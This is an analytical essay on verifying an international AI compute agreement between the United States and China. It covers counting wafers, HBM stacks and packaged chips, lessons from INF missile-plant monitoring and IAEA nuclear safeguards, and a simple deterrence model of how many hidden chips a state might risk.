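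Monitoring the exits covers everything a site makes, including the output of machines inspectors do not know about. The number of shipments looks manageable. SemiAnalysis forecasts advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC in 2026. Wafers commonly travel in boxes of 25, so a producer making that many would ship about 80 boxes a day. Counting them narrows the wafer term without anyone entering the fab, but does not distinguish good dies from bad ones. In the earlier invented example, the maker processed 120,000 wafers a year with 60 dies on each. Every percentage point of yield that inspectors could not confirm would correspond to 72,000 dies, enough for 36,000 two-die packages.

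Packaging plants are a better place to count chips, in China as in Taiwan, because inspectors who count finished chips don't need to know either yield. In the same example, a packaging count accurate to within 1 per cent would reduce the uncertainty about the maker's output from 100,000 chips to 4,000, the same as the uncertainty for the importer.

But verifiers have to know about all the packaging plants, and in China the work could move between several companies. Counting HBM stacks as they leave the memory fabs would help verifiers notice if they had missed a plant. If the memory fabs had shipped 4 million stacks and the known packaging plants could account for only 3 million, inspectors would know to look for the missing million, which would be enough for 125,000 packages at eight stacks each.

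Some AI chips may not contain HBM. The draft agreement's commentary proposes recognising AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM. If Epoch AI is right about the Ascend 950PR, that test would miss half of the chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The commentary also describes AI chips as easy to tell from other chips, but elsewhere says that fabs are harder to monitor than missile plants partly because it is hard to judge a chip from the outside. Both claims could be true if inspectors were allowed to open and test a sample.

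Once a chip has a serial number or, better, a cryptographic identity, inspectors can follow it to a data centre and check later that it is still there. They do not have to look at every chip. Baker gives a formula for the size of the random sample:

chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

For a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 of the million chips on a register are missing, inspectors need to examine about 230. If the register held ten million chips and 10,000 were missing, they would need to examine about 2,300.

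Checking serial numbers on a sample of chips reduces the uncertainty about declared stock and retirements. The draft agreement would help by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip, and by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. But a sample cannot reveal a chip that its fab never registered, so serial numbers cannot replace the counts made earlier in production.

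### What the four proposals ask for

| Proposal | What verifiers would monitor in production | What both states would have to accept | How ready the methods are, in the authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Machines, output on the line, purchases, exits and floor plans | Inspectors and instruments at cutting-edge fabs | Mostly adaptations of proven nuclear methods |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Registered plants, inventories and each transfer of components | Inspections, cameras, staff interviews and shared export controls | Fab inspections within a year, materials tracking in one to three years |
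| Baker and colleagues | The chain of custody of AI chips | Monitoring devices on chips, interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Methods based on people need little preparation, hardware needs much more research |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | HBM, processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly | A halt at any plant that verifiers cannot monitor | Sufficient if governments adopted it today |

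Baker gives the most detail about fabs, but offers the design to show that a reliable system could exist, not to recommend it. Baker and colleagues concentrate on how owners use their chips. One of their options is a chip that works only while it complies with the rules, and they warn that the supplier of such a chip may be untrustworthy. The problem is worse for a state that makes its own chips, since the fab under suspicion would also make the mechanism that enforces compliance.

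*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates feasibility as "high" when no major technical obstacle remains. Its time estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the authors have low confidence in most of them. The "within a year" estimate for fab inspections therefore means that the world already knows how to inspect a fab, not that SMIC or Intel would admit inspectors. Scher and his co-author leave the details of tracking chip production to future work, and the draft agreement leaves its monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

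The draft agreement's rule on halting production would affect the two countries differently. If verifiers could not monitor SMIC, China would lose most of its domestic processor dies. If they could not monitor the fabs in Arizona, American companies would still have TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, if those were monitored. Another clause would partly favour China by requiring that any sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country, have the consent of a council initially made up of the United States and China. Washington already blocks many sales to Chinese fabs, whereas Beijing would gain a say over new machines for Intel and for TSMC in Arizona.

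### Finding a fab that nobody declared

None of these counts covers a plant the verifier does not know about. To find such plants, states would rely mainly on national technical means, along with suppliers' records and informants.

A large advanced fab can draw around 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre. It also needs a very large clean building, a steady supply of pure water and gases, and substations that are visible from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites as ready to look for fab construction now, and notes that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect digging underground. But it warns that satellites may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings, and the same could be true of fabs. Analysts have already located the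 Huawei-linked fabs and SMIC's connected buildings, but they have had much more trouble working out what those fabs produce.

Chemicals and raw materials are less informative than buildings because ordinary chipmakers buy them too. Scher and his co-author doubt that such materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Machines are more specific, and Baker proposes that verifiers monitor toolmakers' sales for purchases that can't be matched to a declared fab.

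Even a small hidden fab could matter. If it processed 1,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the invented maker's volume, and 40 per cent of its dies worked, it could supply the processors for about 115,000 finished chips a year. In the earlier illustration, one lithography machine handled 5,000 wafers a month, so a tool register could rule out such a fab only if it accounted for every machine. However, the finished chips would also need about 1.15 million stacks of HBM and a packaging plant. An accurate count of HBM would therefore limit how many of the fab's processors could become finished chips, at least for designs that use HBM.

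Staff are another source of evidence. Scher and his co-author estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or fabrication, and think it is feasible to check that they are not working on secret projects. According to the draft agreement, the main AI hardware companies have about a million employees, of whom only a small part are core technical staff, and monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring the individuals. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers, partly in the hope that people involved in a violation would themselves be afraid of superintelligence. That fear seems less likely to motivate a technician who maintains etching machines than an AI researcher.

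The nuclear record suggests that intelligence agencies would find most undeclared facilities. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. According to Baker, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran. The fourth state was Iraq, where the IAEA had exceptional powers. Baker found no case in which ordinary inspections led the IAEA to a secret facility.

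A tip about a fab would then have to lead to an inspection. The draft agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council has to approve each one by consensus. This is a serious weakness, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A consensus rule may be the only one that Washington and Beijing would sign, but it would mostly limit challenge inspections to cases where a compliant state wants to show that it hasn't cheated.

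Tool registers will also become less useful as China learns to make its own machines, since foreign sellers will have no record of them. Scher and his co-author expect that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could make covert production infeasible for years, because the supply chain is so narrow. This depends on China being unable to make the machine that is hardest for it to replace, which at present is the lithography machine. Once China can make its own, a verifier will have to count tools inside China as well as chips.

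Chipmaking machines are easier to count than chips. An advanced lithography system is about the size of a bus, and a factory makes far fewer of them than a fab makes wafers. Baker proposes exit monitoring for toolmakers as well as fabs, where the supply is concentrated enough. If China started producing these machines in quantity, the factory assembling them might be the most useful place in the country to put inspectors.

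### The precedent at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union once monitored the exits of each other's factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to monitor one of the other's plants for 13 years. American monitors lived beside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and Soviet monitors lived beside a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

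According to Baker, about 30 monitors stayed near the plant without entering it and watched a fence fitted with sensors or with cameras and lights. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave by one of a few designated exits, with advance notice. There, the monitors could measure and weigh it, and in some cases X-ray it.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it continued to make the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that partly resembled the SS-20. The monitors therefore had to tell the two missiles apart without seeing the production line. Chip inspectors would face a similar task at a fab that also made phone processors.

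The treaty's monitoring rights applied to only one plant and expired in 2001. Russia later developed a missile that broke the treaty, and the United States did not accuse it of a violation until about five years after development began. Baker still considers the wider system a success, because Washington probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage.

Chips differ from missiles in ways that weaken the precedent. INF monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a processor die is smaller than a matchbox, so chip monitors would have to check every parcel. In addition, Votkinsk and Magna each made weapons for one customer, whereas a fab handles the confidential designs of many companies.

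If each side opened one plant to the other's monitors, the United States would also learn more than China. American monitors outside an SMIC fab could count wafers that carry Huawei's dies. Chinese monitors outside an Intel fab would see mostly ordinary processors, and at TSMC in Arizona they would see only some of the dies for American AI chips. To learn as much as Washington did at SMIC, Beijing would need a count at TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan.

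Governments could start with less than a full system. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. For chips, the equivalent might be a joint count at a few packaging plants, with fabs added later if neither side regretted the first step.

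### Equal access, unequal costs

The main objection to these inspections is that a Chinese engineer could learn much more in Arizona than an American could in Shanghai, because TSMC and Intel have more advanced processes than SMIC. Scher and his co-author expect that what inspectors learn about AI software may be out of date within months or a couple of years. Manufacturing secrets stay useful longer. SMIC was five years behind TSMC at 7 nm, so even an old process recipe could save it time.

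While export controls continue, inspections would expose China's weaknesses, because the figures that help a verifier also help US officials decide what to restrict next. Counts of HBM would show how quickly CXMT was overcoming the shortage that holds back Huawei's production. Yield data would show how well SMIC copes without EUV machines, and a tool register would show which foreign machines it still depends on. Washington already has estimates of these things, but they differ widely, and inspections would replace them with figures close to the true ones. The United States would risk less from similar disclosures because China does not control the supply of most of the machines that American fabs need.

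The draft agreement would make the imbalance worse in one respect. It restricts research that would improve AI chip manufacturing, and it gives a council on which Washington has a veto control over sales of chipmaking machines. If both countries stopped improving their processes, TSMC would remain at 3 nm or below and SMIC at 7 nm, so even though the rule would be the same for everyone, it would keep China behind for as long as it lasted.

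One option is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them verify compliance with the treaty. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, hosts escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment, which inspectors could check for tampering. A fab could similarly cover its machines and keep inspectors off the production floor. This would protect process recipes fairly well, particularly if monitors stayed at the exits. It would do less for China, whose most sensitive information includes the production totals being verified.

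Another option is to measure only outputs. Any agreement that relied on chip accounting would already require each state to declare its finished chips, so counting them at the packaging plant would reveal little more. It is harder to confirm that there are no other packaging plants, because that also requires counting dies and memory. Anyone who knows how many wafers left a fab and how many working dies arrived for packaging can calculate the yield.

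An outside agency could hold both sets of numbers and tell the two governments only whether they matched. Scher and his co-author describe a similar arrangement for AI training, in which a trusted data centre would check a reported training run and reveal only whether the report was correct. Inspectors from third countries might run such an agency. The draft agreement, however, requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Understandably, neither government is likely to accept an outsider's word that the other has no hidden chips. But neutral inspectors who forwarded all their data to Washington would protect China's secrets no better than American inspectors would. The parties would have to choose between checking the evidence themselves and keeping it confidential, or agree on a short list of figures that both could see.

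Washington could also promise not to use inspection data when it designs export controls. Beijing would have trouble checking that promise, because American intelligence might have discovered the same facts independently. A freeze on new chipmaking controls while inspections continued would be easier to check, since the United States publishes its controls. But a freeze would conflict with advice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which favours stronger export controls on chipmaking because they leave fewer countries to monitor. And if inspectors reported that CXMT's output was doubling every year, American officials would have to leave the controls unchanged or expect Beijing to expel the inspectors.

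## Whether states that only import chips would accept unequal certification

The United States and China might sign an agreement that kept inspectors out of their fabs. A verifier could then certify an importer such as a Gulf state, but not the two countries with the most compute. Importers would open their data centres to inspectors without learning whether the United States and China were following the rules. Importers have some power to object, because chips that go missing in one country can turn up in another, and a verifier needs the importers' help to find them.

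### What importers could object to, and what they could withhold

No government has yet been offered a compute treaty, so the closest evidence is how chip buyers have responded to American export conditions. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked US draft rule that would have set conditions by the size of a purchase. According to Fudan, a company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have had to disclose its tenants, its business model and the architecture of its AI models. A purchase of more than 200,000 would also have required security assurances from the host government and investment by the recipient in the American AI industry. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026.

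Fudan University calls this kind of review largely one-way transparency, and argues that visits by US officials would infringe the host country's sovereignty. Fudan is a Chinese university criticising American policy, so its objections are weak evidence of what buyers think. Buyers' actions suggest that they will accept demanding terms to get chips. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. In 2025 Washington authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia.

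A Gulf state that accepts a seller's terms gets chips in return. But a treaty might require it to accept audits of chips it already had, by a body that could not audit the seller's own country.

An importer that refused unequal certification could keep inspectors out of its data centres and withhold its customs and electricity records. The Gulf states could also withhold money, as well as the land and power American companies want for new data centres. A small importer acting alone would have little leverage, since sellers could stop supplying it. Several importers acting together could leave a large number of the world's chips unaccounted for.

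India seems the most likely to hold out for special terms, because it has done so before. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it eventually negotiated its own safeguards agreement, which covers the facilities India designates as civilian.

### How nuclear safeguards came to have two tiers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. They kept their weapons and promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country. Each of these states declares how much material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors measure the material, compare it with the accounts and watch the facilities with cameras. Chip accounting would work in much the same way.

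The five weapon states have no such duty. To reduce complaints about discrimination, they signed agreements with the IAEA that opened some of their civilian facilities to inspection. In 2024 these agreements covered ten facilities: one in the United States, one in Russia, two in China, three in France and three in Britain, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). The IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide that year. A weapon state can also withdraw material from safeguards if its agreement allows.

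In 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it provides more information about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors "complementary access", meaning visits to places beyond the usual inspection points. Baker notes that the protocol makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site. The five nuclear-weapon states have their own versions. The American version provides for complementary access in terms similar to other countries' protocols, the British and French versions provide for limited access, and the Chinese and Russian versions provide for none.

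If a state has both agreements and the IAEA finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion: that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. This is the nuclear equivalent of certifying a country. For 2024, the IAEA reached these results:

| States | Number | What the IAEA concluded remained in peaceful use |
|---|---:|---|
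| Comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocol, broader conclusion drawn | 75 | All nuclear material |
| Comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared material |
| Comprehensive safeguards only | 31 | Declared material |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items covered by their agreements |
| The five weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities, unless withdrawn |

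The number of broader conclusions for 2025 was again 75, and 63 evaluations were unfinished, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The NPT gives weapon states different duties, so nobody expects them to prove that they have no weapons. A compute agreement could be harder to defend. If the United States and China promised to respect the same limits as everyone else, they would only have to declare their compliance, while importers would have to prove theirs.

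### What the inequality cost, and why most states stayed

One drawback was weaker verification. With some exceptions, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insist that the Additional Protocol remain voluntary. They also want the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Brazil cites a text that NPT members adopted in 2010, under which the protocol should become universal once nuclear weapons are eliminated. Even Indonesia, which adopted the protocol and received the broader conclusion, objects that some states can exempt material and facilities.

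So the inequality gave governments a respectable reason to refuse the access inspectors need to look for secret sites. Some may have used it as a pretext. Iran also rejects demands that go beyond its basic agreement, but it has never credibly explained the uranium particles inspectors found at undeclared locations.

The NPT's members also failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022. Disputes about both disarmament and regional security contributed.

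Importers might also worry about their safety. In June 2025 Israel, which is outside the NPT, and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A year later the European Union noted that the IAEA still could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared before. A government deciding whether to give inspectors a list of its data centres might remember that safeguards did not protect these sites.

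Even so, almost every state joined the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Much of the treaty's value to a non-weapon state comes from the limits it puts on other non-weapon states. It gives South Korea some assurance about Japan, for example, and Argentina some assurance about Brazil. Few countries could have built a bomb anyway, and several that could were under American protection. Suppliers of reactors and fuel also made safeguards a condition of trade.

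The trade incentive would carry over well to chips, but the mutual reassurance probably would not. Malaysia has little reason to fear a hidden data centre in Thailand. It is more likely to worry about undeclared American or Chinese compute, the two stocks that the agreement could not certify.

### Japan is a producer, and the IAEA certifies it

Japan is a counterexample, in the nuclear case, to the asymmetry claim that a state cannot be certified if it controls production. Japan enriches uranium and has facilities for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either technology can produce material for weapons. Yet the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for Japan every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)* (2026).

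Japan has this despite holding a large stock of plutonium. The industry association JAIF puts Japan's separated plutonium at about 9.9 tonnes at home and 34.5 tonnes in Britain and France. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. The domestic stock alone is more than 1,200 significant quantities.

Inspectors have unusually good access in return. Materials from NMCC, which processes Japan's safeguards data, list comprehensive safeguards, the wider declarations and complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and near-real-time accountancy, in which operators update the plutonium balance frequently instead of waiting for an annual stocktake. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. For a nearby plant that will turn plutonium into fuel,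 engineers have developed instruments that take measurements unattended and send them to inspectors.

Japan began discussing safeguards for Rokkasho with the IAEA in 1988, when there was no model for safeguarding such a large plant, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. A multinational forum spent the next four years working out recommendations, and construction began only afterwards. Chip inspectors, by contrast, would mostly have to fit their equipment into working fabs. The packaging plants that TSMC and Chinese companies have yet to build offer a better opportunity, because their designers could plan the exits and counting points in advance.

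Japan also accepted inspection willingly, because it had renounced nuclear weapons, relied on the United States for its defence and needed foreign uranium. Neither the United States nor China has comparable reasons to let outsiders examine its chip industry. Japan's case therefore shows that inspectors can certify a producer that wants to be certified, but an agreement between rivals would need stronger evidence.

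No one has tested the arrangement at full scale either. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that the owner of the Rokkasho plant has postponed its completion 27 times, and that the local governor expects the current deadline of March 2027 to slip too. The IAEA has so far based its conclusions about Japan on a smaller plant at Tokai, test runs at Rokkasho and the plutonium in storage.

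### At a large plant, a small error is several bombs

Rokkasho's full capacity is 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The owner's plan for 2030 is half that, and would yield 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). At the same ratio, the full 800 tonnes would yield 6.4 tonnes. If inspectors could measure that flow to within 1 per cent (an assumed figure), the uncertainty would equal eight significant quantities:

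6,400 kg × 0.01 ÷ 8 kg = 8

The same percentage error was harmless at Tokai, which separated only 259 kg of plutonium in 2004 according to *Data*, an account of Japan's plutonium by the citizens' group CNIC.

| Plant | Plutonium a year | A 1% error | Error that equals 8 kg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 3.1% |
| Rokkasho, plan for 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 0.25% |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 0.125% |

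The amount a state could divert without much risk is larger still. Suppose the 64 kg is one standard deviation of the yearly balance. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.65 standard deviations, or about 105 kg. A diversion would have to be twice that, about 210 kg or 26 significant quantities, before they had a 95 per cent chance of noticing it.

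Counting more often helps inspectors detect sudden losses. In a monthly balance of 533 kg, a 1 per cent error is 5.3 kg, and inspectors would have the same chance of noticing a loss of about 18 kg. A state that took a little each month could still accumulate more than that. CNIC makes the same point about annual balances, where discrepancies that are each below 8 kg can add up to more than 8 kg over several years. Random errors would partly cancel over time, but errors from a badly calibrated instrument would not.

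Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) claimed that Rokkasho could lose tens of kilograms a year without the IAEA detecting it. Greenpeace was campaigning against the plant, but its figure fits the arithmetic above. PNNL, an American national laboratory, found that throughput and measurement limits also made it hard to meet the IAEA's detection goals at Barnwell, a large US plant built in the 1970s.

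The Japanese government answers that inspectors do not rely on material balances alone. Someone diverting plutonium would also have to get it past seals and cameras, then process it in secret. The IAEA certifies Japan by combining several imperfect checks with a judgement about the whole country. This is encouraging for fab-owning states, because it means a verifier could certify one without counting every chip, if it had enough other evidence and the parties trusted its judgement.

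### Where chips are different

The IAEA can compare any error in its plutonium accounting with 8 kg, the amount it treats as significant. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent amount for chips, so a verifier could not say whether a given margin of error was too large.

Setting a threshold would be difficult. Suppose negotiators chose 25,000 H100-equivalents. A 1 per cent error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 8,800, about a third of the threshold. A 1 per cent error in the Institute for Progress's forecast for American buyers would be about 196,000, nearly eight times the threshold. By that standard, the United States would be much harder to certify than China. If negotiators instead allowed every country the same percentage error, the United States could hide many more chips than China. The threshold would also need regular revision as algorithms improved, and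 negotiators would have to settle these disagreements again each time.

Old gaps in the records matter less for AI chips than for nuclear material, because a hidden chip loses much of its value within a few years. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, which is one reason the IAEA still asks about work that Iran did before 2004. But rapid obsolescence also makes slow procedures less useful. Japan received the IAEA's broader conclusion more than four years after its Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999, and a chip designer could replace its leading product twice in that time.

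Chips are also much more widespread than nuclear material, and many ordinary companies own them. A verifier might therefore want to exempt countries that declare only a few chips. In 1974 the IAEA similarly simplified safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. Its board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about the 15 states that still use it. The loophole would probably be worse for chips, because smugglers could route them through an exempt country.

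### What might persuade importers to accept

A guaranteed supply of chips is probably the strongest inducement to accept unequal certification, judging by what the Gulf states have agreed to in exchange for chips. But importers might fear that Washington would break the guarantee over an unrelated dispute. The IAEA has addressed a similar fear by keeping a reserve of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their suppliers. A stockpile of chips would soon be out of date, so importers would need a right to a share of current production. China could be a second supplier, but it does not yet make enough chips for itself.

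Importers could instead receive access to compute in data centres abroad. This would leave fewer countries to inspect, and would suit governments that want to use AI without building large sites. But importers would still depend on whoever runs the data centre, who could monitor their work or disconnect them. The treaty would also need to specify how much compute they receive. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna (2026) complains that the IAEA spends most of its regular budget on safeguards, which leaves technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran has its own reasons to criticise safeguards, but other importers would be right to notice that the benefits lacked the secure funding that inspections had.

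Neither supply nor access would answer the complaint about fairness, but identical written duties would come closer. Every state would have to keep its undetected margin below the same limit, but the evidence it had to provide would depend on how it obtained its chips. An importer would provide purchase records and admit inspectors to its data centres. A state with its own fabs would also accept counts at its packaging plants and memory fabs. The United States and China would then face more intrusive inspections than anyone else, which importers might find easier to accept than an exemption. But if the two countries refused the extra inspections or failed to meet the limit, the identical wording would only draw attention to the difference between them and the importers.

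The great powers could also promise to accept equal treatment later, but the nuclear record gives importers good reason to distrust an open-ended promise. More than fifty years after the NPT took effect, all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting those of the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

A deadline would give the promise more force. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members without nuclear weapons could have made renewal depend on disarmament. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for commitments they could not enforce. Chip importers could insist on a deadline, for example by having their duty to admit inspectors lapse after five years unless the United States and China had opened their packaging plants to inspection by then.

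## How doubt on both sides affects a US–China bargain

Importers can press for better terms, but the United States and China must both want an agreement for there to be one. Each would have to sign knowing that the other might own chips that inspectors had not counted. Some analysts think this doubt rules out a bargain, but the two sides might accept it because they would share it. Much depends on how good detection has to be to deter cheating.

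### How much detection is enough

A state that has signed an agreement can comply and receive whatever the agreement is worth to it, such as a slower and safer race. It can also cheat and hope that nobody notices. If p is the chance that the other side detects the cheating, a state that goes by expected payoffs complies when:

value of compliance ≥ (1 − p) × gain from undetected cheating − p × loss if caught

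Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance is worth 10, getting caught costs 20, and successful cheating brings a gain of 40. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10, the same as complying. Any higher chance makes cheating the worse choice. If successful cheating brings only 20, a 25 per cent chance is enough, because 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 is also 10. In general:

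detection needed = (gain − value of compliance) ÷ (gain + loss if caught)

An agreement can therefore deter both sides equally even if one is much harder to check. If hidden chips were worth 40 to China and 20 to the United States, the United States would need a 50 per cent chance of catching China, while China would need only a 25 per cent chance of catching the United States. If the gains were reversed, the same detection rates would not deter the United States. With 40 to gain and a 25 per cent chance of being caught, it could expect 25 from cheating and only 10 from complying.

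Deterrence is a lower standard than certification, because the verifier only has to make hiding chips a bad bet.

A country that cheats also chooses how many chips to hide. A larger stock is more useful but harder to conceal. The numbers in this table are again invented. Compliance is still worth 10, and getting caught still means a loss of 20.

| Chips hidden | Chance of detection | Gain if undetected | Expected value of cheating |
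|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 10% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 500,000 | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| 2 million | 80% | 45 | −7 |

Only the middle option, hiding half a million chips, beats compliance. The smallest stock is almost undetectable, but it isn't worth the trouble. A verifier could make compliance the better choice by raising the chance of finding the half a million chips from 30 to a little over 40 per cent, and could ignore the smallest stock.

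### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a state loses its gain when it gets caught, which is not always true. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing that would stop it. If a cheating state keeps half of a gain of 40 after getting caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If it keeps the whole gain and nobody punishes it, even certain detection will not deter it.

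Honest states also risk false accusation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a clerical error makes a compliant state look guilty, leaving it with a payoff of −20 instead of 10. The expected payoff from compliance then falls from 10 to 7, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 55 per cent. A verifier who reacted to smaller discrepancies would catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent states.

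The formula also doesn't account for time. Discovering a hidden cluster after five years is a different problem from discovering it after a month. The value of compliance can fall after an election or a succession, even if inspections stay the same.

The most important omission is that a government's reasons for complying depend on whether it thinks its rival is complying too. Doubt about the rival can therefore damage an agreement that would otherwise deter both governments from cheating.

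### What half a million hidden chips would be worth

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed public attempt to quantify a hidden project. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, then raise the permitted level of AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040.

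In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. About half of that total is used for open AI research, which therefore has about 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

The plan aims to have owners declare about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, gives an expected figure of 98.5 per cent. The undeclared remainder would be two or three million H100-equivalents, based on the stock in early 2029. A verifier could reach the 99 per cent target and still miss enough compute for four projects of the size in the scenario.

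The scenario's covert-project supplement gives a wider range. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the scenario. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

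*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5 per cent of world compute. The two medians are consistent if the world's stock has grown to about 300 million chips by the time the deal starts. The 99 per cent target applies to a still later date, because declaring and checking so many chips would take years.

Neither figure for hidden chips looks too high. Epoch AI's central estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 already exceeds the scenario's 500,000. By 2029, however, the size of everything else has changed.

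A fixed percentage also becomes a weaker standard as the stock grows. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that under the plan the world's compute would increase about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If the stock started at 200 million, 1 per cent of the later stock would also be 200 million, as much as the whole world had in 2029. To keep undeclared compute below two million, verifiers would have to account for 99.99 per cent of the later stock.

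The number of old chips that have gone missing will not grow, so verification depends mostly on tracking new ones. Astral Codex Ten calls control over the supply of new chips easy, because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. That seems optimistic, because it is hard to count output at a fab that keeps its yields secret. A persistent 1 per cent undercount there would soon matter more than all the chips smuggled before the deal.

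### Who would gain more from hiding them

The AI Futures Project calculates that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips, the hidden ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is one reason the plan's target is to finish its AI safety work in about ten years.

Plan A would make training code and methods public so that regulators and rival companies could see whether a new technique was dangerous, but covert projects could read them too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38 per cent of total AI progress would leak to covert projects in usable form under full openness, compared with 7 per cent under the strictest alternative, which would keep auditors in long-term isolation. Openness would therefore make each hidden chip more valuable, even as it helped everyone judge what declared chips were doing.

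The same author thinks the United States could probably hide about as much compute as China, but says the team has analysed the American case less closely. Forethought puts the United States' share of compute before the deal at 80 per cent, China's at 8 per cent and everyone else's at 12 per cent. Half a per cent of the world's compute would then equal about 6 per cent of China's stock and 0.6 per cent of America's.

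If the agreement works as intended, this comparison exaggerates how much more tempted China would be to cheat, because the two countries' gains are probably much closer than ten to one. Inspectors would stop both countries from using declared chips for forbidden training, so only hidden chips could be used for it. Half a million hidden chips could do roughly the same amount of training in either country. An American project might get more out of them if its staff were better, and a Chinese project might value them more if China would otherwise stay behind.

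If the two sides are about equally tempted to cheat, the compliance model offers limited reassurance, because both would need similar chances of detection. Under the model, unequal detection is acceptable only if the side more tempted to cheat is also more likely to be caught.

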